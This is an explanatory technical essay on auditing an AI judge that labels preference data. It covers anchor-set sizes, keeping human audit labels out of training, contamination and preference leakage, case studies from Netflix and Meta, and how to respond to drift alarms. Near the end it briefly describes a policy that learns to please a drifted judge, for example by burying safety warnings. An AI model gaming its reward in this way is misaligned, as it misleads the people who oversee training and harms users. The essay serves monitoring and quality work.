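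According to the protocol, which uses 100 items by default, 30 to 50 items are enough to detect a change in kappa of more than 0.05 "with reasonable confidence" when labels have two options. The protocol includes no calculation to support this claim, and the sampling error is too large for the claim to be true.

With balanced two-way choices, a change of 0.05 in kappa is a change of 2.5 percentage points in agreement, or 1.25 labels in a set of 50 anchors. In a set of 30, a single changed label moves kappa by 0.067, which is enough to trigger a warning.

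Both versions label the same anchors, which removes much of the noise, and a fair assessment of the claim has to account for this. Suppose a new version labels 10% of pairs differently, half of them better and half worse, so it is exactly as good as the old one. The table gives its chances under the protocol's thresholds.

| Anchors | Pass | Warning | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24% | 39% | 37% |
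| 50 | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| 100 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| 200 | 69% | 28% | 3% |

With 50 anchors, a new version of the judge that is as good as the old one has only about an even chance of passing. A version whose agreement over all traffic is 5 points lower, a drop in kappa of 0.10, should fail but will pass about 30% of the time.

A significance test would avoid most of the false alarms but would almost never detect a small change. On 50 anchors, about five labels would differ between the two versions. Even if all five had become worse, a 10-point fall in agreement, a two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.06. To detect a change of 0.05 in kappa with 80% power, the company needs

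n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.025² ≈ 1,250 anchors

where 0.10 is the share of labels that differ and 0.025 is the change in agreement. If only 5% of labels differ, about 630 are enough.

A set of 30 to 50 anchors is still useful as a quick check for breakdowns, such as the edited prompt that reversed every verdict in Zhu's batch of eight. A larger set is also affordable. At $0.67 a comparison, people could label 1,250 anchors for about $840, and each pass by the judge would cost about $15. Specialist pairs, such as health advice, would cost more to label, but the company pays for labels only when it creates or renews the set.

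### Choosing the anchors and renewing them

Camuffo and colleagues recommend making 60% of the set clear examples, 30% borderline cases and 10% unusual ones. Verdicts on borderline pairs are the most likely to change when the judge does, so these pairs are useful for detecting a change. But they also make the change look larger than it is, because most traffic isn't borderline. The company can detect changes without overstating them by drawing its main anchor set at random from traffic and keeping a separate group of difficult pairs, whose results it excludes from the agreement figure.

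Zhang and Yang found this kind of exaggeration. Half of their 48 anchors were research proposals chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed. On the anchors, Gemma 4 scored proposals 0.30 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did. On 220 other proposals, selected without regard to their flaws, the difference was 0.11 and could have been zero.

Their results also show why the anchors have to come from the pipeline's own traffic. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave nearly all the research proposals the same score but still distinguished good from bad on 48 code-review items, so a company that tested it only on code would have missed the problem with proposals.

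Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version goes into service. It checks first whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the order of items has changed by more than the judge's normal variation, and finally whether all the scores have moved up or down together. Only the first two changes would affect preference labels. They set their thresholds after seeing most of their data, so the evidence for those thresholds is limited to two later model changes, both of which the audit classified as expected.

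Anchors become less useful with age. The prompts stop resembling current traffic, the responses come from policies that the company no longer uses, and the stored labels may reflect old guidelines. Li recommends renewing anchors periodically but doesn't say how often. It makes sense to renew them after a major revision of the guidelines, when a new kind of traffic appears, or when a policy's responses look very different from the old ones. Whoever edits the judge's prompt shouldn't see the old or new anchors.

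The company should never replace a few anchors at a time within the same set. Camuffo and colleagues treat any edit as the start of a new version, because results from before and after it aren't comparable. It is safer to run the old and new sets together for a while. Suppose the current judge agrees with people on 78% of the old anchors and 74% of the new ones. The same judge labelled both sets in the same week, so the four-point difference comes from the pairs or their human labels, and 74% becomes the baseline for the new set. If the company had swapped the sets without this overlap, it would have seen a four-point fall and might have blamed the judge.

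Before setting the new baseline, the company also has to compare the current judge's results on the old set with the launch results. If the judge has lost three points, the new baseline will include that loss, and later comparisons won't reveal it. If the company renews its anchors every quarter without this check, the judge could lose a point or two each time without ever triggering an alarm.

If the guidelines change but the anchor pairs are still typical, people can relabel the pairs instead of replacing them. The company can use the new labels to measure how well the judge follows the current standard, but it should also keep the old human labels so that it can still compare the judge's performance with its performance at launch.

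## Keeping audit data out of training

At 600 audits a week, the example company collects 31,200 human labels a year. These are its only labels that don't come from a judge, so its engineers will want to train on them. But once a model, or a person adjusting it, has learned from a pair's human label, that pair is no longer a fair test of the model, because the model may do well on it without doing any better on the rest of the traffic.

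### How audited pairs reach what they measure

| Route | Estimate that becomes too favourable | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training the policy | The policy's win rate on the audited prompts | The policy wins less often on new prompts |
| Training a reward model | The reward model's agreement with people | Agreement is lower on fresh pairs |
| Fine-tuning the judge | The judge's agreement with people | Agreement is high on old pairs and lower on fresh ones |
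| Putting pairs in the judge's prompt as examples | The judge's agreement on those pairs and similar ones | The judge is almost always right on the examples |
| Editing the rubric after reading errors | The gain from the edit | The edit helps much less on pairs the editor hasn't read |
| Setting a confidence threshold | The error rate above the threshold | Fresh labels above the threshold contain more errors |
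| Choosing among checkpoints (saved versions of a model) | The score of the chosen checkpoint | The winner scores lower on new pairs, while the average of all the candidates barely changes |

The last three routes involve only human decisions, with no training on the pairs, so keeping the audit files out of the training system isn't enough.

A small leak can hide a decline in the judge. Suppose 20 of the company's 200 anchors end up as examples in the judge's prompt, and the judge now gets all 20 right. If its agreement on the other 180 is 0.78, its agreement on the whole set is 0.802, enough to conceal a two-point fall. The leak also obscures the cause, because agreement holds steady on the anchors but drops on fresh pairs, as it would if the data or the reviewers had changed instead of the judge.

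### Choosing the best of 20 judge prompts

Suppose the company writes 20 judge prompts and compares them on the same 200 audited pairs. Each prompt would truly agree with people on 0.78 of all traffic, so none is better than the others. The standard error of each score is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 200) = 0.0293. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so if the prompts' errors are independent, the best score should be about

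0.78 + 1.87 × 0.0293 = 0.835

The company would then report a gain of 5.5 points that doesn't exist.

Prompts for the same model produce many of the same errors, which reduces the effect. If the errors of any two prompts have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Two prompts that label 10% of pairs differently have an error correlation of about 0.71, and the best of 20 such prompts should score about 0.81.

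| Equally good prompts compared | 200 pairs, independent errors | 200 pairs, correlation 0.71 | 1,000 pairs, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.814 | 0.798 | 0.795 |
| 20 | 0.835 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| 100 | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.813 |

The comparison does no harm, because the winner is as good as any other prompt. But keeping 0.835 as the new baseline would be a mistake, because fresh audits would soon give about 0.78 and the company would investigate a fall that never happened. It can avoid this by scoring the winner once on 200 new pairs.

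Prompts often differ in practice. Camuffo and colleagues found that small choices, such as the prompt's wording or the model used, moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They also warn against trying prompts until one gives the desired result, which they compare to p-hacking, where a researcher varies an analysis until something is statistically significant.

Model developers have made selections of this kind on a public leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers, several of whom work for Cohere, a competing developer, showed with simulations and their own submissions that publishing only the best score inflates ratings. They want the site to publish every score permanently. A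 company can similarly record the scores of all 20 prompts internally, so that anyone reading the winner's score knows how many prompts it beat.

### Reusing pairs after seeing the results

The calculation above assumes that the company wrote all 20 prompts before scoring any of them. Usually an engineer looks at the result, edits the prompt and tries again. This is *adaptive reuse*, and it can inflate the score more. At 0.78 agreement, the judge makes 44 errors on 200 pairs. An engineer who reads all 44 and adds an instruction to fix each one could bring the score close to 1 with a single new prompt, but the judge might be no better on other pairs.

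Much less direct use of the test data can also make results misleading, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random features each and labeled every example at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half the examples for training and set aside the other half as a *holdout set* for checking the result. A simulated analyst found features that correlated with the label in the training half, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout half, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, even though the analyst had used that set only to check one feature at a time.

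Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst asks for an average, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
2. The algorithm calculates it on both the training set and the holdout set.
3. If the two figures are within a set margin of each other, after some random noise, the algorithm returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
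4. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a margin of 0.04, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. In theory, the number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them count against the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats that condition as a limitation and proposes that researchers instead develop hypotheses on one set of data and use the holdout only to confirm them before publication.

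Thresholdout needs far more data than a human audit provides. Under the theorem, measuring 20 judge prompts to within 5 points each, with 95% confidence overall, requires about 4.5 million holdout pairs even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, but their experiment still had 10,000 holdout examples.

A second algorithm in the same paper, SparseValidate, is easier to adapt because it returns only yes or no. The company could check whether a prompt's score on 200 sealed pairs is above a fixed threshold, and retire the pairs after the first yes. Until then the engineer sees only "no", which gives no clue about individual pairs, so 20 attempts count as 20 tests planned in advance. To keep the overall chance of wrongly passing a prompt at 5%, each test is allowed a 0.25% chance of error, and a prompt must score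 at least 0.862 to count as better than 0.78. A prompt with a true agreement of 0.85 would pass only about a third of the time. With 1,000 pairs the threshold falls to 0.817, and that prompt would almost always pass.

### Why a leak is hard to find afterwards

*Contamination* is the presence of test items in a model's training data. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, caused it deliberately and followed its effects through later training. They trained two copies of each of four small open models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on a further 25 billion tokens (fragments of words). For one copy of each model, they inserted the test questions from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (programming problems) five times each in the first 2 billion tokens.

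The contaminated copies' scores jumped and then fell back, and by the end of this training they were barely higher than the clean copies' scores. The researchers then trained both sets of copies on practice questions that were not from the tests, and the gap reopened to more than 2 points in nearly every case, reaching 4 points for the smallest model. A check just before that step would have found almost nothing, so a company should repeat its leakage test after every stage of training.

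The contaminated copies gained only on the leaked questions after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked answers. After reinforcement learning, they also gained somewhat on similar questions that hadn't leaked, which suggests that part of the improvement was real. The error bars don't cover variation between training runs, and the tests measured problem-solving rather than judging, so these gains may differ in size for a preference judge.

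Software that looks for traces of test items in a trained model isn't a dependable alternative. Most detectors rely on a model giving higher probabilities to text it has trained on. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that after a contaminated model went through reinforcement learning, every detector tested did worse on every benchmark, even though the further training didn't make the model forget the test items. A company therefore needs to prevent leaks and keep records, because it may not be able to find a leak later.

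Training data can also raise a test score without containing any of the test items. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Such a gain is misleading on a public leaderboard, because readers take the ranking to reflect general quality. A preference pipeline is meant to learn its own users' preferences, so a similar gain would be welcome there if it also held for users whose data the model hasn't seen.

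### Preference leakage

A policy's score can be inflated even if no audited pair leaks into training. If the judge that labelled the training pairs is also used to choose between new policies, it may reward habits the policies learned from its labels. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, examined the more general problem of a judge scoring a model that learned from the same judge or a related one.

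In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and small "student" models were then trained on each set of answers. The three large models judged the students against each other. To calculate the leakage score, a student's win rates from its own teacher and from another judge are averaged. The score is the percentage by which the teacher's win rate exceeds that average. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6%. If the average win rate were 50%, a student would win about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other model. The score was higher when the judge was more closely related to the source of the training data.

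| Source of the students' training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the same family | 2.8% |

These figures come from one combination of models. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero.

In one experiment, which resembles a preference pipeline, the large models labelled pairs of responses instead of writing answers, and the students learned from the labels by direct preference optimization. The leakage score fell to 5.2%. For a student with an average win rate of 50%, that would mean a win rate of about 52.6% from the judge that supplied the labels and 47.4% from the other, still enough to decide between two similar policies. The models are old, and the leakage score uses no human labels, so it doesn't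 measure which judge was closer to human preferences.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' responses, so asking a judge whether it is biased is unlikely to help, but human labels can. In a separate test on pairs that people had labelled, Li, Sun and colleagues measured how much more often a GPT-4 judge wrongly favoured models trained on GPT-4's output than other models. Adjusting the judge's scores with an extra held-out set cut the difference from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the prompt did not reduce it (18.3). A company that makes such an adjustment has tuned its judge on the pairs it used, so it needs different pairs to measure the result.

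### Keeping the data apart

The example company can close most of these routes with a few rules.

1. Draw the audit pairs before anyone labels them, and mark them at once as closed to training. If reviewers need until Friday and the pipeline sends pairs to training every night, a pair chosen on Monday will otherwise be in the training data before its human label exists. A company that stratifies by the judge's confidence has to let the judge label first, and should hold the whole batch back until the draw.
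2. Keep related pairs on the same side. Pairs from one prompt or one conversation share most of their text, and a user may ask about her blood-pressure tablets every month. If one of her pairs is an anchor, none of her others should be used to tune the judge.
3. Remove near-duplicates from the training data, not from the audit sample. Repeated questions are part of the traffic, and an audit that leaves them out no longer represents it. Exact matching isn't enough, because, as Kocyigit and Yildirim note, earlier work found that paraphrased and translated test items also inflate scores.
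4. Restrict access. Engineers who work on the judge should get a single agreement figure for the anchors, without the pairs or their labels. If the judge runs on a provider's servers, the provider necessarily receives the prompts and responses, so the contract should forbid training on them. The human labels never have to leave the company.
5. Give each file a version number and store its hash, or digital fingerprint. This proves that the file is unaltered, but not that nobody has read it.
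6. Log every use, with the date, the person, the judge version, the result and any decision that followed. Without the log, nobody can tell whether a score of 0.835 came from one prompt or the best of 20.

### Testing for a leak

The basic test compares the judge's agreement on old audit pairs with its agreement on fresh ones. Higher agreement on the old pairs could mean that they leaked into training or that they are easier. If the company still has a judge from before the possible leak, it can run that judge on both sets to measure the difference in difficulty.

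| | 600 old audit pairs | 600 fresh pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from before the possible leak | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1 point |
| Current judge | 0.84 | 0.78 | 6 points |

The gap has grown by 5 points. If the two judges label about 10% of pairs differently, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the growth is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison is valid only if reviewers labelled both sets by the same standard.

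With a planned control group, the company can check whether the judge has learned specific audited pairs without needing the old judge. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) builds a test of leak detectors by putting a random half of the problems from two mathematics competitions into a model's training data and keeping the other half out. Similarly, whenever the company releases audited pairs for training, it can keep a random part of them sealed. The released and sealed pairs have the same age, traffic and reviewers, so if the judge later does better on the released pairs by more than chance would explain, it must have learned those pairs specifically.

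### Sealing human labels or releasing them

Teams disagree about what to do with audited pairs after the audit. Some would permanently bar them from training. A total ban is easy to enforce, whereas a rule with exceptions depends on everyone remembering which pairs are exempt. Teams can also use the held-out pairs for tests they haven't yet planned, such as checking how next year's judge would have handled this year's traffic. And the contamination studies suggest that the company may not notice if audited pairs leak into training.

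Others would use the pairs for measurement first and then release them for training. At $0.67 a comparison, a year of audits costs about $20,900, and specialist labels cost much more. The AURA study found that even a few human labels can be valuable for correcting a judge's labels. Sealing every label means either leaving known errors in the judge uncorrected or paying for a second set of labels to correct them.

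For fresh audit pairs, measuring first is statistically valid. Let S be this week's sample, J the current judge, and J′ the judge after training on S. The company calculates J's agreement on S and records it before training starts, so nothing that happens later can change the figure. Next week it draws a new sample, S′, at random from that week's traffic. J′ was fixed before the draw, so its expected agreement on S′ equals its true agreement on that traffic:

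E[agreement of J′ on S′ | J′] = true agreement of J′

By contrast, the agreement of J′ on S will usually be too high, because J′ has learned from S. The company must therefore never use scores on S as evidence that J′ or any later judge is good. It can still reanalyse the labels that J gave before the release, for example to check an old week for errors on children's doses. A betting test can also continue across the release, because each bet concerns only the next pair.

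A figure counts as "recorded first" only if it is final, with ties and disagreements between reviewers already settled. If the company can change how it counted ties after seeing how the new judge performs, recording the figure first no longer protects the estimate.

The argument fails for anchors because the company needs to score them again. Suppose it records the launch judge's 0.78 on the anchors, trains on them, and gets 0.90 from the new judge. The 0.78 is still correct, but the 0.90 is inflated by an unknown amount, and so is every later result from a judge built on that one. Li avoided this by keeping the anchors out of all other calibration. Once anchors leak into training, a shift in their results still means the judge has changed, but it no longer shows how the judge treats other pairs.

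The best policy for most companies is to release most of the fresh pairs and seal the anchors. The company can also seal a random 10% of each week's audits, or about 3,100 pairs a year, costing about $2,100. These sealed pairs serve as the control group for leakage tests and can supply new anchors when the old set needs renewing.

### Anchors, fresh pairs and a correction set

This policy divides the human-labelled pairs into three sets. The *correction set* holds everything the company may use to improve the judge.

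| | Sealed anchors | Fresh audit pairs | Correction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Random pairs set aside in advance | 600 random pairs each week | Released audit pairs, flagged pairs, searches for weak groups |
| Use | Detecting judge drift | Measuring current agreement; confirming a change to the judge | Fine-tuning, prompt examples, rubric edits, thresholds, comparing prompts |
| Who sees the human labels | The audit team | The audit team, until it has recorded the estimate | Anyone working on the judge |
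| When pairs leave | At renewal, or after any exposure | Once the estimate is final, except for the sealed 10% | Never returned to the other two sets |

The correction set itself needs to be divided. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, software revises the judge's rubric using errors from one part of the human-labelled data, chooses the best version on a second part and measures the gain on a third. The team, at Netflix, also adds its weekly audit samples to the first two parts. On one criterion, a simpler version of the method made the judge worse at every revision. This was visible in the scores on the second part, so the software in effect kept the original rubric.

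The example company can compare its 20 prompts on the correction set, then use the best one to label the next week's 600 fresh pairs alongside the current judge. If the two judges differ on 10% of pairs, the standard error of the difference in agreement is about 1.3 points, so one week gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3.6 points. The company records the result before it releases the pairs. If the new prompt fails, the company tests the next candidate on the following week's sample.

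Anchors become a less reliable test of the judge when the company uses them to decide on changes to it. Weekly checks don't have this effect while the judge stays the same. If the company rejects a new prompt because agreement on the anchors fell, and keeps rewriting it until agreement recovers, it is tuning the prompt to the anchors. With 1,250 anchors, picking the best of five equally good prompts would inflate the score by about 1.4 points if their errors were independent, and repeated rewriting could inflate it more. The company should decide in advance how many such decisions it will base on one anchor set, count them in the log, and move the set to the correction set when it reaches the limit.

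## Running the audit and responding to an alarm

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* gives one of the fullest published accounts of a running audit, from Netflix. Netflix's system writes short messages telling members why a title might appeal to them, usually by comparing it with something they have watched. Three AI judges each pass or fail every message on one criterion. If a message fails, the generator tries again up to three times, using the judge's stated reason, and the system drops any message that still fails. The judges handled hundreds of thousands of messages a week. They assess single texts instead of choosing between two, so a preference pipeline can copy the routine but can't assume the same results.

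### Netflix's weekly check

Each week the team samples about 300 messages from three strata: messages that passed without revision, messages that passed after revision, and messages that the system dropped. The team uses the same stratification every week, with extra weight on newer titles. Sampling dropped messages is important because members never see them, so nobody else would notice if a judge had become too strict.

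At least three people label each message, and the majority label is the reference. The team then scores the judge on three measures: the share of bad messages it rejected, the share of good messages it passed, and how often it rejected a bad message for the same reason people gave. It also scores each rater against the same majority labels. The judge triggers an alert if its score on any measure falls below

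average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The team applies this test to the whole sample and separately to new titles.

After the check, the team adds the audited messages to the data for tuning the judges' rubrics. An alert triggers an automatic revision of the rubric using this larger dataset, but a person has to approve the new version before it goes live, and the team keeps the earlier rubric so it can switch back. A preference pipeline needs this approval step even more, because labels from a badly retuned judge would go straight into training.

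No alert fired during a five-week online trial with tens of millions of members, so the team has tested the retuning process only offline. All the evidence comes from experiments lasting months, so the team can't say how well the process would work with changes over several years.

Reviewers still found faults that the agreement figures didn't show. Whether some messages were acceptable depended on how confidently they made a claim. Other messages compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts, and others met every criterion but were confusing to read. A judge and a rater can agree on such messages because they follow the same incomplete rubric. When a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for both the judge and the raters.

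### The threshold with three raters

Netflix's threshold adjusts to the difficulty of each week's sample, but it is unreliable with only three raters. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation calculated from three of them will be less than half the true value about 22% of the time and more than one and a half times the true value about 11% of the time. On each measure, a judge exactly as good as the average rater would fall below the threshold in about 2% of weeks if the team knew the raters' true average and spread, but in about 11% of weeks when it estimates them from three raters.

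More disagreement among the raters also lowers the threshold:

| Three raters' scores | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest score at which the judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.885, 0.880, 0.875 | 0.880 | 0.005 | 0.870 |
| 0.900, 0.880, 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.020 | 0.840 |
| 0.900, 0.880, 0.740 | 0.840 | 0.087 | 0.666 |

In the last row, one careless rater allows the judge to lose more than 17 points without an alert.

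A third problem is that the test is too strict, because each rater helps to form the majority label and the judge does not. A rater can differ from the majority only when the other two raters both disagree with that rater. If three raters and the judge are each right on 85% of items, with independent errors, each rater will match the majority on 87% of items, but the judge will match it on only 81%. On 300 items, two standard deviations would be about 4 points, so this judge would usually fail even though it is as accurate as the raters.

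These problems partly offset each other, but the amount changes from week to week. Netflix reports that its judges passed every time, but it doesn't report their scores or the threshold. Teams that copy the method should score each rater, along with the judge, against only the other raters. They should estimate the spread from several weeks of data. They also need a fixed lower limit, such as the example company's launch baseline minus the loss it tolerates.

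### A judge that failed its first audit

An audit at Meta found a serious fault as soon as it began. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes AI judges that check conversations between customers and businesses' chatbots. One of their tasks is to find conversations in which the chatbot could have answered but didn't. To score the judges on this task, the researchers subtracted the share of good conversations wrongly flagged from the share of bad ones correctly flagged. A perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.

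The judges had been in production for over a year, and all the measures of their individual parts looked acceptable, but their first audit score was −0.022. They had seemed useful because people worked alongside them and corrected their mistakes. In later audits, the score rose to 0.22, 0.33 and 0.55. Meta changed the guidelines, the judges and the reviewers' training over the same period, so the study can't show which change helped most.

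Meta also audits its reviewers. They label conversations without seeing the judge's verdict, and a stronger reviewer settles any disagreement. Every two weeks the reviewers take a test on conversations with known labels, and Meta has reassigned reviewers more than 70 times because of the results. When a score falls too far, Meta investigates both the judge and the reviewers. Such investigations raised the share of failed conversations found on one product from 0.58 to 0.80.

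Late in the study, the reviewers' labels began to match the reference labels every time. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect. If the example company's reviewers suddenly begin to agree on every pair, the company should likewise check that they are still working independently.

### A schedule for the example company

| When | What the company does |
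|---|---|
| Every week | People label 600 fresh pairs: 360 everyday chat, 120 coding and 120 health. Two more people label a random 60 of these. |
| Every week, and after any change to the judge's model, prompt, rubric or settings | The judge relabels all 1,250 anchors. |
| Every quarter | People relabel 200 old anchors, mixed in with fresh pairs and without seeing the stored labels. |

Other published schedules are lighter. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), which describes a recommendation system, has experts check the judge at major version updates and retrains it if its performance has dropped a lot. For long studies, Camuffo and colleagues suggest quarterly checks in addition to their reruns after each change. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* suggests recalibrating the judge about once a quarter to keep up with clinical guidelines.

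Such intervals may suit a judge that labels a few thousand documents, but the example company's judge would produce 1.3 million labels between quarterly checks. The company's traffic and policy can also change while the judge's version stays the same. Thresholds need adapting too, because the company's reviewers disagreed with the judge on 22% of pairs at launch, and the healthcare review's 15% limit on overrides would therefore keep the judge under formal review permanently.

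Even 600 audits a week provide limited precision. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used confidence sequences to measure how often AI judges agreed with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. The most efficient method needed about 1,970 human labels to narrow the interval to 7 percentage points. The company would need more than three weeks to collect that many.

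### Reviewer hours

The budget below assumes that a reviewer needs 3 minutes for a chat pair, 8 for a coding pair and 6 for a health pair. These are guesses, and the company should replace them with its own timings after the first week. The budget also assumes eight part-time reviewers, who meet for half an hour a week to discuss the guidelines.

| Work | Labels a week | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
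| Everyday chat pairs | 360 | 18.0 |
| Coding pairs | 120 | 16.0 |
| Health pairs | 120 | 12.0 |
| Two extra labels on 60 pairs | 120 | 9.2 |
| Old anchors, averaged over the quarter | 15 | 1.1 |
| Weekly meeting of eight reviewers | | 4.0 |
| Drawing the sample, analysis, reading comments and disagreements | | 8.0 |
| Total | 735 | 68.3 |

The total is a little under two full-time jobs. At $30 an hour, it would cost about $2,050 a week. The estimate of $0.67 per comparison for short summaries would suggest a much lower cost. Doctors or pharmacists would charge more for the health pairs. If the company has to save money, it should cut chat pairs before it cuts the extra labels on the 60 pairs, because it needs those labels to tell whether the judge or the reviewers have gotten worse.

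The budget covers only normal weeks. An alarm can easily double the audit hours for two weeks, so the company needs reviewers it can call on at short notice.

### Confirming the alarm and finding the cause

Suppose the provider updates the judge at the start of week 12, and agreement on everyday chat falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The alarm goes off at the end of week 14, after about two weeks' worth of audits and another week for reviewers to finish labeling and the company to process the labels.

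The company first looks for mistakes in the audit itself. Someone may have changed how ties count, applied the wrong sampling weights or imported one reviewer's labels twice. The company should also recalculate agreement leaving out one reviewer at a time, in case one person caused the fall.

It then has people label 200 new random chat pairs, which takes about 10 hours. The audits that triggered the alarm tend to exaggerate the fall, because a run of unlucky pairs makes an alarm more likely. The new pairs give an estimate without that bias. But a good result on them isn't enough to dismiss the alarm, because if true agreement is 0.75, below the company's limit of 0.78, a test on 200 pairs will miss the fall about 70% of the time. The company should add the new labels to the running test and treat the alarm as real unless it finds a mistake.

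To find the cause, the company reruns the anchors and compares the earlier and current judges' verdicts with each other and with the reviewers' new labels. It uses the result to decide which training labels are suspect and how to repair the judge.

| Cause | Suspect labels | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Judge drift | All labels since the judge changed, until the company has cleared the unaffected strata | Restore the earlier version or correct the new one |
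| Data drift | Labels on the new kinds of pair | Improve the judge on those pairs, and send them to people until it is ready |
| Change in the human standard | Labels on which the old and new guidelines differ | Give the judge the new guidelines |
| Careless reviewers | None, unless the repeated audit finds a fall | Retrain or replace the reviewers and repeat the audit |

If the guidelines have changed, someone has to decide how far back to apply the new ones. A rule that health answers must state drug interactions first might justify relabelling a year of health pairs, but a new preference for fewer emoji probably doesn't.

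### Holding new labels and tracing old ones

Once the company knows which strata the fault affects, it stops sending new labels from those strata to training. If the diagnosis takes more than a day or two, it should stop earlier, because each day adds another 10,000 chat labels. The pipeline can keep collecting pairs and storing the judge's labels, which the company may be able to use after checking them.

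Holding back chat also changes what the policy learns. Chat is 70% of the data, and without it the policy would train on two coding pairs for every health pair. The company can fill the gap with chat pairs from before the fault, or pause training.

Next, the company has to decide how far back the suspect labels go. It should go back to the last period in which the audits gave adequate evidence that agreement was above the limit, because a week without an alarm may still have been bad. With one week of 360 chat audits, measured agreement must be at least 0.816 to show with 95% confidence that true agreement is above 0.78. A healthy judge with true agreement of 0.80 would reach that only about a quarter of the time. With four weeks of audits combined, measured agreement of 0.798 is enough.

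Suppose weeks 8 to 11 had a combined agreement of 0.81. The suspect period is then weeks 12 to 14. At 100,000 pairs a week, this three-week delay leaves 300,000 suspect labels, 210,000 of them on chat pairs. The other 90,000, on coding and health pairs, remain suspect until the company has evidence that the new judge still labels those pairs correctly.

An average over four weeks can hide a fall in the last week, so the company should also check the weekly anchor results and the log of changes to the judge. If the anchor results were normal in week 11 and worse in week 12, the judge probably changed between the two runs. Anchors can't show when data drift began, and it may have begun gradually.

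Most suspect labels are correct. A 10-point fall in agreement adds about 21,000 errors to the 210,000 chat labels, on top of the 42,000 disagreements expected from a healthy judge. A smaller fall can add more errors in total because it takes longer to detect. If agreement fell to 0.75, the alarm could take about five months to go off, and the judge would have labeled about 1.5 million chat pairs by then.

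### Relabelling or discarding

People can't relabel 210,000 chat pairs, because at 3 minutes each that would take 10,500 hours, or about five years for one person. If the judge has drifted and the earlier version is still available, that version can relabel them for about $2,500 at the price used earlier, $12 per 1,000 judgments. The company should store each new label and its judge version beside the old ones, so that it can later tell which labels a given policy learned from.

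Relabelling with the earlier judge won't help if the cause was data drift, because that judge does no better on the new pairs. The company can hold the new pairs until it has a repaired judge, or discard them. Discarding them is reasonable when they are few and similar pairs arrive every week, but a bad choice if they are the only examples of a new language or task.

Another option is to keep only the pairs on which several judges agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) built preference data for grammar correction by keeping pairs on which three AI judges were unanimous and discarding those on which they split two to one. Four people checked 50 pairs of each kind. Where they reached a consensus, the AI label matched it on 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones.

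Unanimity therefore seems to identify better labels, though the samples were small. More than a fifth of the unanimous labels were still wrong by the human standard, and the filter can't remove an error that all three judges share. The filter also removes many close comparisons, so the policy would train mostly on easy pairs.

### Rolling back trained models

If the suspect labels haven't been used in training, the company doesn't need to do anything more. Otherwise it has to trace every reward model and policy that learned from them. It should discard any affected reward model and train a new one on repaired labels, since any policy trained with the old one would keep learning from the errors.

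To decide what to do about the policy, the company can have human reviewers compare it with the last version trained only on cleared labels. The reviewers would see both versions' responses to 400 fresh chat prompts without knowing which version wrote which. This takes about 20 hours and gives the win rate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The company can't use the suspect judge for the comparison, because the policy has learned to write what that judge prefers.

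The newer policy may win the comparison despite the damage, because three weeks of other improvements may outweigh it, so the company should also look for the particular fault. If the judge had begun to favour long, friendly answers, reviewers need to check whether the newer policy buries warnings like the one about ibuprofen. A fault like that justifies an immediate rollback, even if people prefer the newer policy overall. If the fault is minor, the company can keep the newer policy, continue training it on repaired labels, and then repeat the comparison.

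A quick fix can limit the harm until a rollback is finished. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o completely, but it had already changed the model's instructions to reduce much of the harm.

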